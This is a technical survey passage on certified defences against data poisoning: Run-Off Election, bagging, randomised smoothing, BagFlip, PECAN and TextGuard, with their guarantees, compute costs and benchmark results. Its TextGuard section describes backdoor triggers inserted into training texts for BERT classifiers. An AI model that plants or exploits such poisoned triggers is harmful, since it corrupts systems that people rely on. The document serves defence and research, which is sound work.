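In all these figures, the attacker can choose a different attack for each test image. Wang and colleagues calculated how many images would stay correct if the attacker had to use the same single poisoned example against the whole test set. With k = 50, DPA then keeps 68.79% of CIFAR-10 images correct and Finite Aggregation with d = 32 keeps 69.34%. This lead of 0.55 points is about half of Finite Aggregation's lead when the attacker can choose a new example for each image. The calculation becomes impractical for larger attacks because it must try every combination of buckets. With 1,600 buckets, there are about 1.3 million pairs and 680 million sets of three.

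### A second round of voting

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) starts from the votes that DPA wastes. A vote for neither of the top two classes does not widen the gap between them, but the classifier that cast it has also scored every class, and these scores show which of the two it ranks higher.

Run-Off Election uses this information in a second round. In round one, every classifier votes for its highest-scoring class. The two classes with the most votes advance to round two, where every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

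The paper's example has seven classifiers, each trained on its own group, with these rankings:

| Classifier | First | Second | Third | Vote in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | dog | deer | cat |
| 2 | dog | cat | horse | dog |
| 3 | cat | fox | dog | cat |
| 4 | cat | dog | deer | cat |
| 5 | dog | cat | fox | dog |
| 6 | horse | cat | dog | cat |
| 7 | fox | cat | dog | cat |

In round one, cat gets three votes, dog two, and fox and horse one each. Under DPA, this would be the final result, and an attacker could make dog win 3–2 by changing classifier 3's vote from cat to dog, so the certified radius would be zero.

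In round two, classifiers 6 and 7 also choose cat, so cat beats dog by 5–2. Changing classifier 3's vote to dog now only narrows the result to 4–3. An attacker needs at least two poisoned examples to change the prediction, so the certified radius is one.

The attacker has more ways to win than in a simple vote, and the certificate has to cover them all. Suppose that ties favour cat over every other class, and dog over fox:

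- Dog can overtake cat in round two. This takes two poisoned examples, which turn the 5–2 result into 3–4.
- Two classes can knock cat out in round one. Turning two cat votes into fox votes gives fox three, dog two and cat one, so this also takes two. With only one poisoned example, cat, dog and fox would tie on two votes each, and cat would go through.
- Fox can replace dog in round two and then beat cat. One poisoned example is enough to put fox ahead of dog, but six of the seven classifiers prefer cat to fox, so fox needs at least three to win.

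Run-Off Election leaves training unchanged. Prediction still takes k forward passes, since each network already computes class scores to choose its top class. The method adds a second vote count and a more complicated certificate calculation.

The method gives no benefit when there are only two classes, because both are always in the run-off and no votes are wasted. It also cannot help when the classifiers all agree.

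### What the certificate costs

The certified radius is the smaller of the guarantees for the two rounds. For the second round, the defender works out how many poisoned examples each rival would need to reach the run-off and how many it would need to beat the winner there. The defender uses the larger number, because the rival has to do both.

In the first round, an attacker has to lift two rivals above the winner at once. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival closes the gap with that rival by two, but it also closes the gap with the other rival by one. The defender has to find the smallest number of moves that closes both gaps. If x and y are the two gaps, then:

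moves(x, y) = 1 + the smaller of moves(x − 2, y − 1) and moves(x − 1, y − 2)

The defender can fill in a table of these values by dynamic programming, starting from the smallest gaps and using earlier entries to calculate later ones. The table has (k + 2)² entries, or 63,504 for 250 groups and about 1.4 million for 1,200.

If 50 classifiers cast 35 votes for the winner and five for each of three rivals, with ties going to the winner, a simple vote is certified against 15 poisoned examples, which could at worst produce a 20–20 tie. To eliminate the winner in the first round of a run-off, an attacker would have to move two rivals ahead of it, each from 30 votes behind. Twenty poisoned examples that moved ten votes to each of those rivals would only leave all three classes on 15, so the first round is safe against 20. If the winner leads each rival 42–8 in a direct comparison, the second round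 is safe against 17. The run-off therefore has a certified radius of 17, compared with 15 for the simple vote.

The entries depend only on the gaps, so the defender can fill in the table once and use it for all test inputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the work per input then grows with the square of the number of classes, because the defender has to check every pair of rivals. There are 36 pairs with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 861 with the 43 kinds of traffic sign. Each pair takes only a table lookup, so checking them all is very little work compared with hundreds of forward passes.

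The table does not apply to Finite Aggregation, where one poisoned example changes several votes and the attacker cannot freely choose which ones. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a different lower bound for that case, so a defender can use Run-Off Election with Finite Aggregation.

### Three hours against forty-seven

On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, training DPA with Run-Off Election took about three hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. According to *Run-Off Election*, Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours on the same card. Training time rose roughly in proportion to the number of networks, since Finite Aggregation trains 4,000 instead of 250, at about 43 seconds each. Prediction also takes d times as many forward passes with Finite Aggregation, 4,000 instead of 250.

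With k = 50, Run-Off Election certifies at least as many test images as Finite Aggregation with d = 32 when 15 or more training images are poisoned. It uses one thirty-second of the training compute, because it trains 50 networks instead of 1,600. At 15 poisoned images, Run-Off Election certifies 36.04% of the test images and Finite Aggregation 36.03%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

Finite Aggregation does better than Run-Off Election against smaller amounts of poisoning, where its gains are largest. Run-Off Election can also slightly lower accuracy on clean data, because the correct class sometimes wins the first round but loses the second. A defender who expects only a few poisoned examples may therefore prefer the larger ensemble, if the extra computation is acceptable.

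Adding Run-Off Election to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.79 percentage points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on the traffic signs. These gains were at least as large as Finite Aggregation's gains over DPA on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but smaller on the traffic signs. Run-Off Election required no additional networks.

Hammoudeh and Lowd found a similar benefit when they added a run-off to their defence based on groups of pixels. With 180 classifiers, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against changes to any 24 pixels rose from 38.53% to 41.60%. The median guarantee rose from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. These guarantees are measured in altered pixels, not poisoned images, so their sizes can't be compared with DPA's.

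Like other voting defences, Run-Off Election requires training many models. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) compares it with a defence that removes the poison with a single run of a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator. The two were about equally robust in the experiments, but the diffusion method preserved more accuracy. Run-Off Election had to be left out of the tests of one attack because it requires training 250 models from scratch.

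### Several networks for each group

Rezaei and colleagues also tested a boosted version of DPA. The defender keeps the k disjoint groups but trains d networks on each, with different random seeds, and combines them into one stronger base classifier. A poisoned example can corrupt all d networks in its group, but they count as only one of the k base classifiers, so the certificate still holds.

Boosted DPA requires as much computation for training and prediction as Finite Aggregation with the same k and d, since both use kd networks on groups of the same average size. Boosted DPA uses the extra networks to make each base classifier more reliable, whereas Finite Aggregation uses them to limit the damage that a poisoned example can do.

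On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 16, boosted DPA with Run-Off Election certifies 27.47% of images against 20 poisoned examples, while Finite Aggregation certifies 19.90% with the same number of networks. For this amount of poisoning, training several networks per group seems to be a better use of computation than training on overlapping groups.

The result for d = 32 is much harder to interpret. When the number of seeds doubles from 16 to 32, certified accuracy at 20 poisoned examples rises by 20 points to 47.61%, while results on the other datasets barely change. Run-Off Election cannot be the cause, because accuracy also jumps with a simple vote, from 25.97% to 46.95%. Averaging over more seeds is also an unlikely explanation, since 16 seeds should already provide most of the benefit. The paper's appendix reports how much results vary between seeds but does not explain the jump.

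This matters because the paper's headline claimed improvement of "around 12%-27%" over the previous best methods depends on boosted DPA, and the top of that range matches the CIFAR-10 result with d = 32. Until someone repeats the experiment or finds the cause, the figure for d = 16 is a safer guide to what the extra training can achieve.

### Voting rules since then

Several defences from 2026 still use a simple majority vote, including those of Ghitu and Wicker for language models and Gosch and colleagues for graphs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also keep the majority vote and tighten only the certificate, which requires knowing how many label flips each classifier can withstand for every class, not just the top two.

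## Bagging and randomised smoothing: random subsets and random noise

DPA and the two methods built on it put every training example into fixed groups, so the defender knows exactly which votes a poisoned example can affect. Bagging and randomised smoothing choose each classifier's training data at random. They predict the class that would win if the defender trained a classifier on every possible random choice. That is far too many classifiers to train, so the defender estimates the result from a sample, which must still be large for the estimate to be good.

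### Random subsets

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, dates from the 1990s and was not designed for security. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also gives a guarantee against poisoning. The defender draws s of the N training examples at random, with replacement, and trains a base classifier on them. The defender repeats this k times, and the classifiers vote. By default, Jia and colleagues used 1,000 classifiers, with subsets of 30 images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

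The guarantee works because a small subset will usually miss the poison. If the attacker replaces r of the N examples, a subset misses all of them with probability (1 − r/N)^s. As in DPA, the certificate assumes the worst, so every classifier whose subset contains poison takes two votes off the winner's lead. The winner stays ahead as long as:

2 × (1 − (1 − r/N)^s) < winner's share of the vote − runner-up's share

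With 100 poisoned images among MNIST's 60,000, about 4.9% of subsets of 30 contain at least one, so the winning class needs a lead of 9.8 percentage points in the vote. With subsets of 100, the figures are 15.4% and 30.7 points. Larger subsets make each classifier more accurate but also more likely to train on poisoned images. With subsets of 100, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned training images. They also proved that certifying a larger radius from the same vote shares requires assumptions about how the base classifiers learn.

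Unlike DPA, bagging allows training itself to be random. The defender doesn't need fixed seeds or deterministic GPU settings.

The largest possible radius depends on the size of the subsets, not on the number of classifiers. Even a unanimous vote is no longer safe once half of all possible subsets contain poison. This limits the radius to 1,370 replaced images for MNIST with subsets of 30, and to 69 for CIFAR-10 with subsets of 500. DPA with groups of 30 MNIST images would have 2,000 groups and could certify at most 1,000 insertions, or 500 replacements. Bagging's limit is higher partly because a replaced image stays in the same subsets and so counts once rather than twice, and partly because several poisoned images often land in the same subset by chance, where they corrupt only one vote.

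This advantage disappears if the attacker knows the draws. An attacker who knew which images each of 1,000 classifiers would train on could control a majority by altering at most 501 images, one from each of 501 training subsets. The defender therefore has to keep the draws secret or make them after the attacker has finished, whereas DPA's hash can be public.

### Why sampling takes so many models

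There are more than 10^143 ways to draw 30 images from MNIST, so the defender can only estimate the vote shares. Suppose that all k trained classifiers vote for the same class. The true share could still be below 100%, because the sample may have missed the subsets that lead to other answers. If the true share is p, the chance that all k classifiers agree is p^k. The defender chooses an acceptable chance of error, α, and finds the p at which p^k equals α:

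lower bound on the winner's share = α^(1/k)

With α = 0.001, the lower confidence limit for a unanimous vote is 0.933 with 100 classifiers and 0.993 with 1,000. With nine classifiers it is only 0.46, so a unanimous vote doesn't establish that the winner has a majority. When the votes are divided, Jia and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion. It gives the same formula when the vote is unanimous.

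The bound in this formula covers one test input. Training a new set of 1,000 classifiers for every input would take too much computation, so Jia and colleagues use the same classifiers for all 10,000 test images. They divide α by 10,000, a Bonferroni correction, so that the chance of even one wrong certificate is still at most 0.001. They also divide α by the number of classes, which is ten, leaving 0.00000001 for each bound.

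The table shows what these corrections do to a unanimous vote. The last column applies the bagging certificate to MNIST with subsets of 30 images.

| Base classifiers (k) | Lower bound, α = 0.001 | Lower bound after both corrections | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.158 | none |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.832 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1,363 |

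After both corrections, at least 27 classifiers must agree before anything can be certified. Going from 100 classifiers to 1,000 adds 500 images to the radius. Going from 1,000 to 10,000, the number Rose and Oprea used, adds only 63, because the radius is already close to its limit of 1,370.

Sampling error weakens the certificate much more when the vote is close. If 600 of 1,000 classifiers vote for one class and 400 for another, the corrected lower bound on the winner's true share is about 0.51. The prediction is then certified against only about 20 replaced images, compared with 210 if the true shares were known to be 60% and 40%. Extra classifiers are therefore most useful on hard datasets, where the base classifiers often disagree.

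The defender must decide in advance how many inputs to certify. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022) point out in *BagFlip* that a defence based on sampling must retrain its models after that many predictions, while a deterministic one can use the same models indefinitely. Planning for a billion inputs instead of 10,000 would reduce the radius for 1,000 unanimous votes only from 1,300 to 1,258, but the 600–400 vote would lose its certificate.

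### Training on small subsets

With 1,000 subsets of 30 images, one epoch of bagging on MNIST covers 30,000 images, half as many as one epoch of training a single ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 subsets of 500 images total 500,000, ten times the dataset. Jia and colleagues trained on a server with eight GPUs. Zhang and colleagues report that training 1,000 MNIST classifiers on a single GPU took about 16 hours, or about 58 seconds per classifier, both for bagging and for their own method. Start-up probably accounts for most of that time, as it does in DPA.

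Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) encountered this overhead in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. With subsets of 10 images, loading the data took far longer than the computation, and the GPU was busy only 1% of the time. They therefore sampled repeatedly from each subset to build a larger dataset of fixed size, and the classifiers then converged within a few epochs. The repeated sampling also gave each class equal weight, which matters because a random subset of 10 or 30 images often contains several examples of one digit and none of another, and a classifier trained on it tends to favour the most common class.

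Their framework covers bagging with replacement, bagging without replacement, and binomial selection, which includes or excludes each example independently. The choice of method made little difference. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s with subsets of about ten images, certified accuracy fell to zero at 868 poisoned images with binomial selection and at 855 and 857 with the other two. On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, the three methods performed almost identically.

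### A shared second stage

The same paper describes a way to save computation when the defender knows that only some classes could contain poison. In the experiment, only the 9s in MNIST were suspect. The first stage of each of the 1,000 base classifiers only decided whether an image was a 9. If it was not, a second classifier identified the digit from 0 to 8. Chen and colleagues trained this second classifier once, on clean data, and all the base classifiers shared it. An attacker cannot affect it, so sharing it does not weaken the guarantee.

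The first stage has an easier task than recognising ten digits, so it can be a smaller network. At prediction time, the shared stage runs at most once per image, however many classifiers vote. The first stage was more than 95% accurate with subsets of ten suspect images, and the second was 99.1% accurate. Together they had higher certified accuracy than ordinary bagging at every amount of poisoning.

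Chen and colleagues expect this design to need less computation but give no training times. The saving is uncertain, because each first-stage classifier also learns from the clean images of the other nine digits. If every classifier trained on all of those images in each epoch, together they would process about 54 million images per epoch, compared with 30,000 in ordinary bagging. The design also depends on knowing that nine of the ten classes are clean, which a defender who collects data from the web usually can't establish.

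### Hash-based bagging

Random draws use some training examples more often than others. With 1,000 subsets of 500 images from CIFAR-10, an image appears in ten subsets on average, but the most frequently drawn image appears in about 25. If the attacker knows the draws, poisoning that image corrupts two and a half times as many votes as poisoning an average one.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced hash bagging, which replaces the random draws with a deterministic hash to limit how many subsets each example can enter. This change to data selection requires no extra classifiers. Since the subsets are fixed, the defender can count the votes exactly and does not need to compute a confidence bound.

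The paper also gives a collective certificate, which assumes that the attacker must use one poisoned dataset against the whole test set. The certificate is the largest number of predictions that such an attack could change. Computing it requires solving an integer programming problem, which can take much more computation than certifying each prediction separately, but it needs no further training.

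### Noise on the whole dataset

Randomised smoothing was originally a defence against small changes to test inputs. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The noise masks a small malicious change, so the change can alter the vote only slightly. All the copies go through the same model, so the defence multiplies the computation needed for prediction but not for training.

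To defend against poisoning, randomised smoothing has to add noise to the training data and train a separate model on each noisy version. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the features of every training example, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats this with new noise for each classifier. An ensemble of k classifiers therefore takes k full training runs. With the same number of classifiers, one epoch covers 2,000 times as many images as an epoch of bagging with subsets of 30 on MNIST, and 100 times as many as with subsets of 500 on CIFAR-10.

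RAB's certificate limits both the number of poisoned examples and the total size of the triggers in the training set. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared trigger sizes. A trigger of size 0.1 in 100 images has a total size of 1, the same as a trigger of size 1 in a single image. RAB can certify against faint triggers in many images, but against large triggers in only a few. To certify a prediction, the defender also has to know upper limits on both the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, as Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in the published version of the paper.

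Jia and colleagues judged that the earlier methods that train every classifier on the entire dataset needed too much computation for the full MNIST collection, so they compared them with bagging only on the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s. Bagging took less time and certified 96.95% of test images against 50 poisoned training images, while the noise-based method and another based on differential privacy certified none. The comparison put the noise-based method at a disadvantage because it certifies a number of altered pixels and labels. Jia and colleagues divided that number by 785, the number of pixels and labels in one example, to convert it into whole images.

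The certificate itself can also require a lot of memory. The noise-based method in that comparison came from *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020), which concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors. The method's published results are for 100 training images. For the full MNIST dataset, its lookup table for certified radii would take up about 8,000 terabytes of memory, according to Zhang and colleagues.

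### Noise without an ensemble

For some simple models, the defender can calculate the effect of the noise instead of drawing noisy datasets and training on them. Weber and colleagues compute the smoothed prediction exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input based on the most similar training examples.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, defend a linear classifier against label flips. Their method is defined as a majority vote over classifiers fitted to every possible random flipping of the training labels, where each label flips with a fixed probability. They don't have to flip any labels in practice because they use least-squares fitting, where the score for a test input is a sum of the training labels with weights that don't depend on those labels. Random flips change the terms of this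 sum independently, so a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits how often the sum falls on the wrong side. The defender finds the tightest such limit by solving a small convex optimisation problem. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

The result is a lower bound on the vote share, not its exact value, but it holds with certainty. It can also be much closer to 1 than a bound from sampling, which makes a large difference to the guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues quote a general-purpose certificate for smoothing. If each label flips with probability 0.4, it gives:

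certified flips = floor(−ln(4p(1 − p)) / 0.162)

Here p is the lower bound on the winning class's share in a task with two classes. With 1,000 sampled classifiers and α = 0.001, p is at most 0.993, so the formula certifies at most 22 flips. If a mathematical bound shows that p is at least 0.9999999999, it certifies 133 flips. A defender would have to train about 69 billion classifiers, all of them agreeing, to reach that value by sampling.

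The method requires a linear model, but the model can use features from a pretrained network or one trained without labels. In distinguishing dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, it kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier to below 1%. On handwritten 1s and 7s, its accuracy without poison was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended model. Levine and Feizi later reached substantially higher certified accuracy against label flips with SS-DPA, though it must train a separate head for each group.

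### BagFlip and PECAN

Like DPA, bagging gives no guarantee against a trigger that would fool even a clean model. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni developed two defences, one based on random sampling and one deterministic, that also cover changes to the test input.

BagFlip combines bagging with noise. It draws a small random subset for each classifier and randomly changes some of the pixels in both the subset and the test input. It adds training noise only to the subset, so it avoids RAB's full training runs. For attacks on the training data alone, the noise helps if the attacker can make only small changes. When an attacker altered one pixel in each of 600 MNIST images, BagFlip certified 46.20% of test images and bagging certified none. But BagFlip lowered accuracy without poisoning from 94.54% to 90.72%, and bagging did better when the attacker could rewrite whole images.

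BagFlip's certificate takes much longer to compute than bagging's. The defender prepares a table that gives the radius for every possible pair of vote counts, which takes 16 seconds for bagging but 85 hours for the exact version of BagFlip. A faster version takes two hours. It ignores subsets with many poisoned examples, because they are very rare when little of the data is poisoned, and makes the guarantee slightly smaller to allow for them. In one example from the BagFlip paper, where each subset has 150 images and 0.5% of the training set is poisoned, considering only subsets with up to six poisoned images makes the calculation about 625 times faster.

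Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, went back to disjoint groups. PECAN trains a network on each group, as DPA does, and then checks each network's answer with a verifier. This is a program that tries to prove that no trigger up to a given size can change the answer. If the proof fails, the network abstains, and the certificate assumes that the attacker controls its vote:

certified radius = floor((proven votes for the winner − proven votes for the runner-up − abstentions) / 2)

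As in DPA, the defender first subtracts one more vote if the runner-up would win a tie. If 100 networks give 70 proven votes for the winner, 10 for the runner-up and 20 abstentions, the radius is 20. If the 20 abstaining networks had also given proven votes for the winner, the radius would be 40.

These are the reported times for MNIST on a single GPU:

| Defence | Base classifiers | Training | Preparing the lookup table |
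|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 1,000 | about 16 hours | 16 seconds |
| BagFlip | 1,000 | about 16 hours | 2 hours |
| PECAN | 600 | 5.0 hours | not needed |
| PECAN | 1,200 | 5.9 hours | not needed |
| PECAN | 3,000 | 10.5 hours | not needed |

PECAN trained three times as many classifiers in two-thirds of the time, but the methods used different networks, so the table doesn't show that disjoint groups are faster to train. PECAN's training times don't always rise with the number of groups. On EMBER, a malware-detection dataset of 600,000 software descriptions, training 200 networks took 1.3 hours and training 400 took 0.6, perhaps because the number of epochs differed. PECAN with 3,000 groups certified more MNIST images than BagFlip at every amount of poisoning when both used the same kind of network, but BagFlip did better against the heaviest poisoning when it used its original network.

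PECAN's formula takes almost no time to evaluate, but the defender has to run the verifier on all k networks for every input. With the small networks in the main experiments, this took seconds. With a stronger verifier and 100 ResNets, certifying one TinyImageNet image took 42 minutes, or about 25 seconds per network. Zhang and colleagues call this infeasible at present and suggest letting similar networks share parts of their proofs.

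The system also abstains when the certified radius is too small for the expected attack. In a test on EMBER with 3,000 groups and 0.1% of the training data poisoned, PECAN reduced the attack's success rate from 67.16% to 2.19%. However, it correctly classified only 42.44% of clean test inputs and abstained on 56.42%, while an undefended model correctly classified 98.37%.

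## TextGuard: splitting words instead of examples

The ensembles described so far divide up training examples, so a guarantee against more poisoned examples usually requires more classifiers. Gupta and Krishna, who applied DPA to the language model BERT, warn that training k models might not be practical for everyone. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead divides up the words inside each text. Backdoor attacks on text often put the same few trigger words into every poisoned example. TextGuard confines those words to a few groups, however many examples contain them, and can certify short triggers with three to nine base classifiers.

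### One sentence, three classifiers

One example in the paper is a negative film review into which the attacker has inserted the trigger "cf": "a soggy, shapeless cf mess ... just a dumb excuse". The defender hashes each word to choose its group. Punctuation marks count as words. With k = 3, the review splits like this:

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| 1 | just, mess, excuse, cf |
| 2 | a, a, shapeless, soggy |
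| 3 | the comma, the dots, dumb |

The defender splits every training text in the same way and gives each part the label of the whole text. The first parts of all the texts form one training set, the second parts another, and so on. The defender then fine-tunes a BERT model on each set for five epochs, with a fixed random seed. To classify a new text, the defender splits it the same way, gives each classifier only the corresponding part, and takes a majority vote.

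The same word always goes to the same group, so only the first classifier receives "cf". It may have learned to associate "cf" with positive reviews. The other two receive only words such as "shapeless" and "dumb", and if both output "negative", they outvote the first.

As with examples in DPA, a word's group has to depend on the word and not on its position. Otherwise an attacker could reach different classifiers by putting the trigger in different places.

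Some attacks use a sentence structure as the trigger, such as a "when" clause at the start of every poisoned text. The defender therefore sorts the words in each group by their numbers in BERT's vocabulary. This removes the original word order, so the attacker can influence the classifiers only through the added words.

### Counting trigger words

A trigger of t different words can reach at most t of the k classifiers, however many texts contain it and however often a word is repeated. The certificate therefore uses the same formula as DPA but counts trigger words instead of poisoned examples. Tolerating t trigger words requires at least 2t + 1 word groups, so four words require nine groups. The guarantee also covers a trigger in the test input, because its words go to the same classifiers at test time. DPA gives no such guarantee if the trigger would fool a clean model.

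Pei and colleagues illustrate the difference with HSOL, a collection of short texts labelled toxic or normal. It has 5,823 training texts, so an attacker who poisons 1% of them alters about 58. By their calculation, DPA then needs at least 116 groups, with about 50 texts in each. If the attacker poisons 10%, DPA needs at least 1,164 groups of about five texts. TextGuard needs three groups for a one-word trigger at either poisoning rate.

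In these figures for DPA, each altered text counts as one change. Levine and Feizi count it as two, so under their rule, defending against 58 altered texts would require at least 232 groups.

The same idea works for data other than text. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence splits pixels and other features, and they point out that this suits records assembled from several sources. An attacker who controls one source can alter a few features of every record. Every group would then contain poison if the defender split the data by example, however many groups there were.

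### Training times

Pei and colleagues timed the defences on three A6000 GPUs, training the base classifiers in parallel. Besides HSOL, they used SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, and AG's News, which has 108,000 training texts on four topics. The table gives certified accuracy against a one-word trigger when the attacker poisons 1% or 10% of the training texts. It covers only test texts that don't already belong to the attacker's target class.

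| Dataset | Defence | k | Time | Certified accuracy, 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextGuard | 3 | 2.3 min | 39.04% | 36.18% |
| SST-2 | DPA | 200 | 10.4 min | 0% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Bagging | 1,000 | 1.1 hours | 0% | 0% |
| HSOL | TextGuard | 3 | 1.9 min | 62.32% | 60.06% |
| HSOL | DPA | 200 | 12.8 min | 12.40% | 0% |
| HSOL | Bagging | 1,000 | 1.5 hours | 5.23% | 0% |
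| AG's News | TextGuard | 3 | 17.9 min | 75.89% | 74.98% |
| AG's News | DPA | 3,000 | 7.1 hours | 0% | 0% |
| AG's News | Bagging | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 0% | 0% |

TextGuard took less than a quarter as long as DPA on SST-2 and about one twenty-fourth as long on AG's News because it trained far fewer models. Each model took much longer to train than one of DPA's, since every TextGuard model learns from part of every text. On SST-2, a TextGuard classifier took 138 seconds, while DPA averaged about 9 seconds per classifier if all three GPUs were always busy.

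DPA's average on AG's News works out at about 26 seconds, although its groups there were about the same size as on SST-2, roughly 35 texts each. The times may include running every classifier on the test set, which is four times as large for AG's News.

In principle, TextGuard could train its whole ensemble with little more computation than a single model. Each word goes to one group, so all k classifiers together process as many words per epoch as one classifier trained on the full texts. A separate set of timings in the paper gives the training time for an undefended BERT model, which allows a rough comparison:

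| Dataset | Average words per text | One undefended model | One of TextGuard's three models | Total for three, relative to one undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 126 s | 138 s | 3.3 times |
| HSOL | 14 | 127 s | 114 s | 2.7 times |
| AG's News | 38 | 2,178 s | 1,074 s | 1.5 times |

Cutting the texts to a third of their length halved the training time per model on AG's News, but saved little or no time on the two collections of short texts. For very short texts, most of the training time probably goes on work that doesn't depend on their length.

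The difference between the defences is larger at prediction time. TextGuard with three groups makes three forward passes, each on about a third of the words, while DPA makes 200 or 3,000 passes on the full text. Three BERT models have about 330 million weights in total, while 200 have about 22 billion and 3,000 have about 330 billion.

### Different guarantees for the same attack

The baselines score zero at 10% poisoning because they have too few groups. On SST-2 the attacker alters 692 texts, but 200 votes can certify a prediction against at most 100 changes. At 1% the attacker alters 69 texts, and DPA could certify a prediction only if at least 169 of the 200 classifiers agreed, which is unlikely because each learned from about 35 sentences. The extra hours of training gave almost no protection against this attack.

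DPA has the advantage against other attacks. Its certificate covers whatever text the attacker writes in a poisoned example, while TextGuard's covers only inserted trigger words and changes in word order. If an attacker adds a new text to the training set, its words will usually fall into all three groups and can influence all three classifiers. TextGuard then certifies nothing, whereas DPA with 200 groups can certify predictions against up to 100 such texts.

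An attacker can also affect every classifier by changing a text's label, because each part of the text carries that label. Many backdoor attacks relabel the poisoned texts as the target class. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the poisoned dataset with one that has the same wrong labels but no trigger. Their certificate proves that the trigger cannot change the prediction, but it does not limit the harm from the wrong labels.

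They measured that harm by relabelling randomly chosen HSOL texts. These are the results with seven groups:

| Share of training texts poisoned | TextGuard, no trigger | TextGuard, certified for one word | Certified for three words | Undefended, no trigger | Undefended, one-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.09% | 56.20% | 12.32% | 96.94% | 0.08% |
| 20% | 51.45% | 35.43% | 8.21% | 95.81% | 0.08% |
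| 30% | 38.97% | 22.46% | 3.54% | 95.17% | 0.08% |

A one-word trigger defeats the undefended model almost completely, but wrong labels alone barely affect it. TextGuard's classifiers are much more sensitive to wrong labels, perhaps because each classifier sees only a few sorted words and so has less evidence to weigh against a wrong label. An attacker who carefully chose which texts to relabel might do more damage than random relabelling did.

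The number of poisoned examples is irrelevant only in a clean-label attack, where the attacker puts the trigger into texts that already belong to the target class. Because no labels change, the certified accuracy is the same whether the attacker poisons 1% of the dataset or 40%.

### Longer triggers and shorter texts

Defending against a longer trigger requires more groups, which leaves each classifier with fewer words. With seven groups, each classifier gets about two words from an average HSOL text. In a clean-label attack, this ensemble correctly classified 82.93% of the test texts without a trigger. Its certified accuracy was 64.17% for one trigger word, 40.02% for two and 15.30% for three.

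Extra groups can also weaken the guarantee against short triggers. When the attacker poisoned and relabelled 10% of HSOL, TextGuard certified 60.06% of test texts against a one-word trigger with three groups and 56.20% with seven. A defender who knew the trigger's length could choose the smallest sufficient k, but the attacker chooses the length.

One attack in Pei and colleagues' practical tests inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". It has five words, so certifying against it would take 11 groups, two more than the largest ensemble in the paper. An average SST-2 sentence would then provide fewer than two words per classifier. If the hash put two of the trigger words in the same group, the attack would corrupt only four classifiers, but the defender can't rely on this when the trigger is unknown.

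Pei and colleagues describe choosing k as a trade-off between accuracy without an attack, computation and the strength of the guarantee. More groups extend the guarantee to longer triggers, but they make each base classifier less accurate and add models to train. Pei and colleagues also note that long triggers are easier to spot, and that TextGuard may work less well for tasks such as question answering, where the relations between words matter more.

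Changing the hash function adds no computation and had a modest effect. With seven groups on HSOL, accuracy without a trigger ranged from 78.66% to 82.93% across three hash functions. The hash function with the highest accuracy had the lowest certified accuracy for three trigger words.

### Joint certification

The simple certificate lets the attacker corrupt different groups for each test text, although a trigger's words always fall into the same groups. Joint certification assumes a single attack on the whole test set, as the collective certificate for hash bagging does, and can therefore prove a higher accuracy.

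Suppose three classifiers vote on three test texts and get each one right by 2–1. Classifiers 1 and 2 are right about the first text, 2 and 3 about the second, and 1 and 3 about the third. An attacker could reverse any one of these results by corrupting a single group, so the simple certificate gives a certified accuracy of zero for a one-word trigger. But whichever group the attacker corrupts, one text keeps both of its correct votes. At least a third of the texts will therefore still be classified correctly, although the defender can't say in advance which ones.

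The defender goes through every set of t corrupted groups. For each set, the defender assumes that the classifiers trained on those groups vote in the worst possible way, and counts how many texts would still be classified correctly. The lowest count gives the certified accuracy.

With seven groups on HSOL, this raised certified accuracy from 61.43% to 64.17% for one trigger word, from 33.25% to 40.02% for two, and from 10.79% to 15.30% for three. It uses votes the defender has already recorded, so it needs no further training or prediction.

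The number of sets to check is small only because k is small:

| Groups (k) | Corrupted groups (t) | Sets to check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 35 |
| 9 | 4 | 126 |
| 21 | 10 | 352,716 |
| 200 | 4 | 64,684,950 |

Checking 126 sets for each of the 7,600 test texts in AG's News takes fewer than a million recounts of nine votes each, which is very little work for a computer. With 200 groups, checking even four corrupted groups would take about 490 billion recounts.

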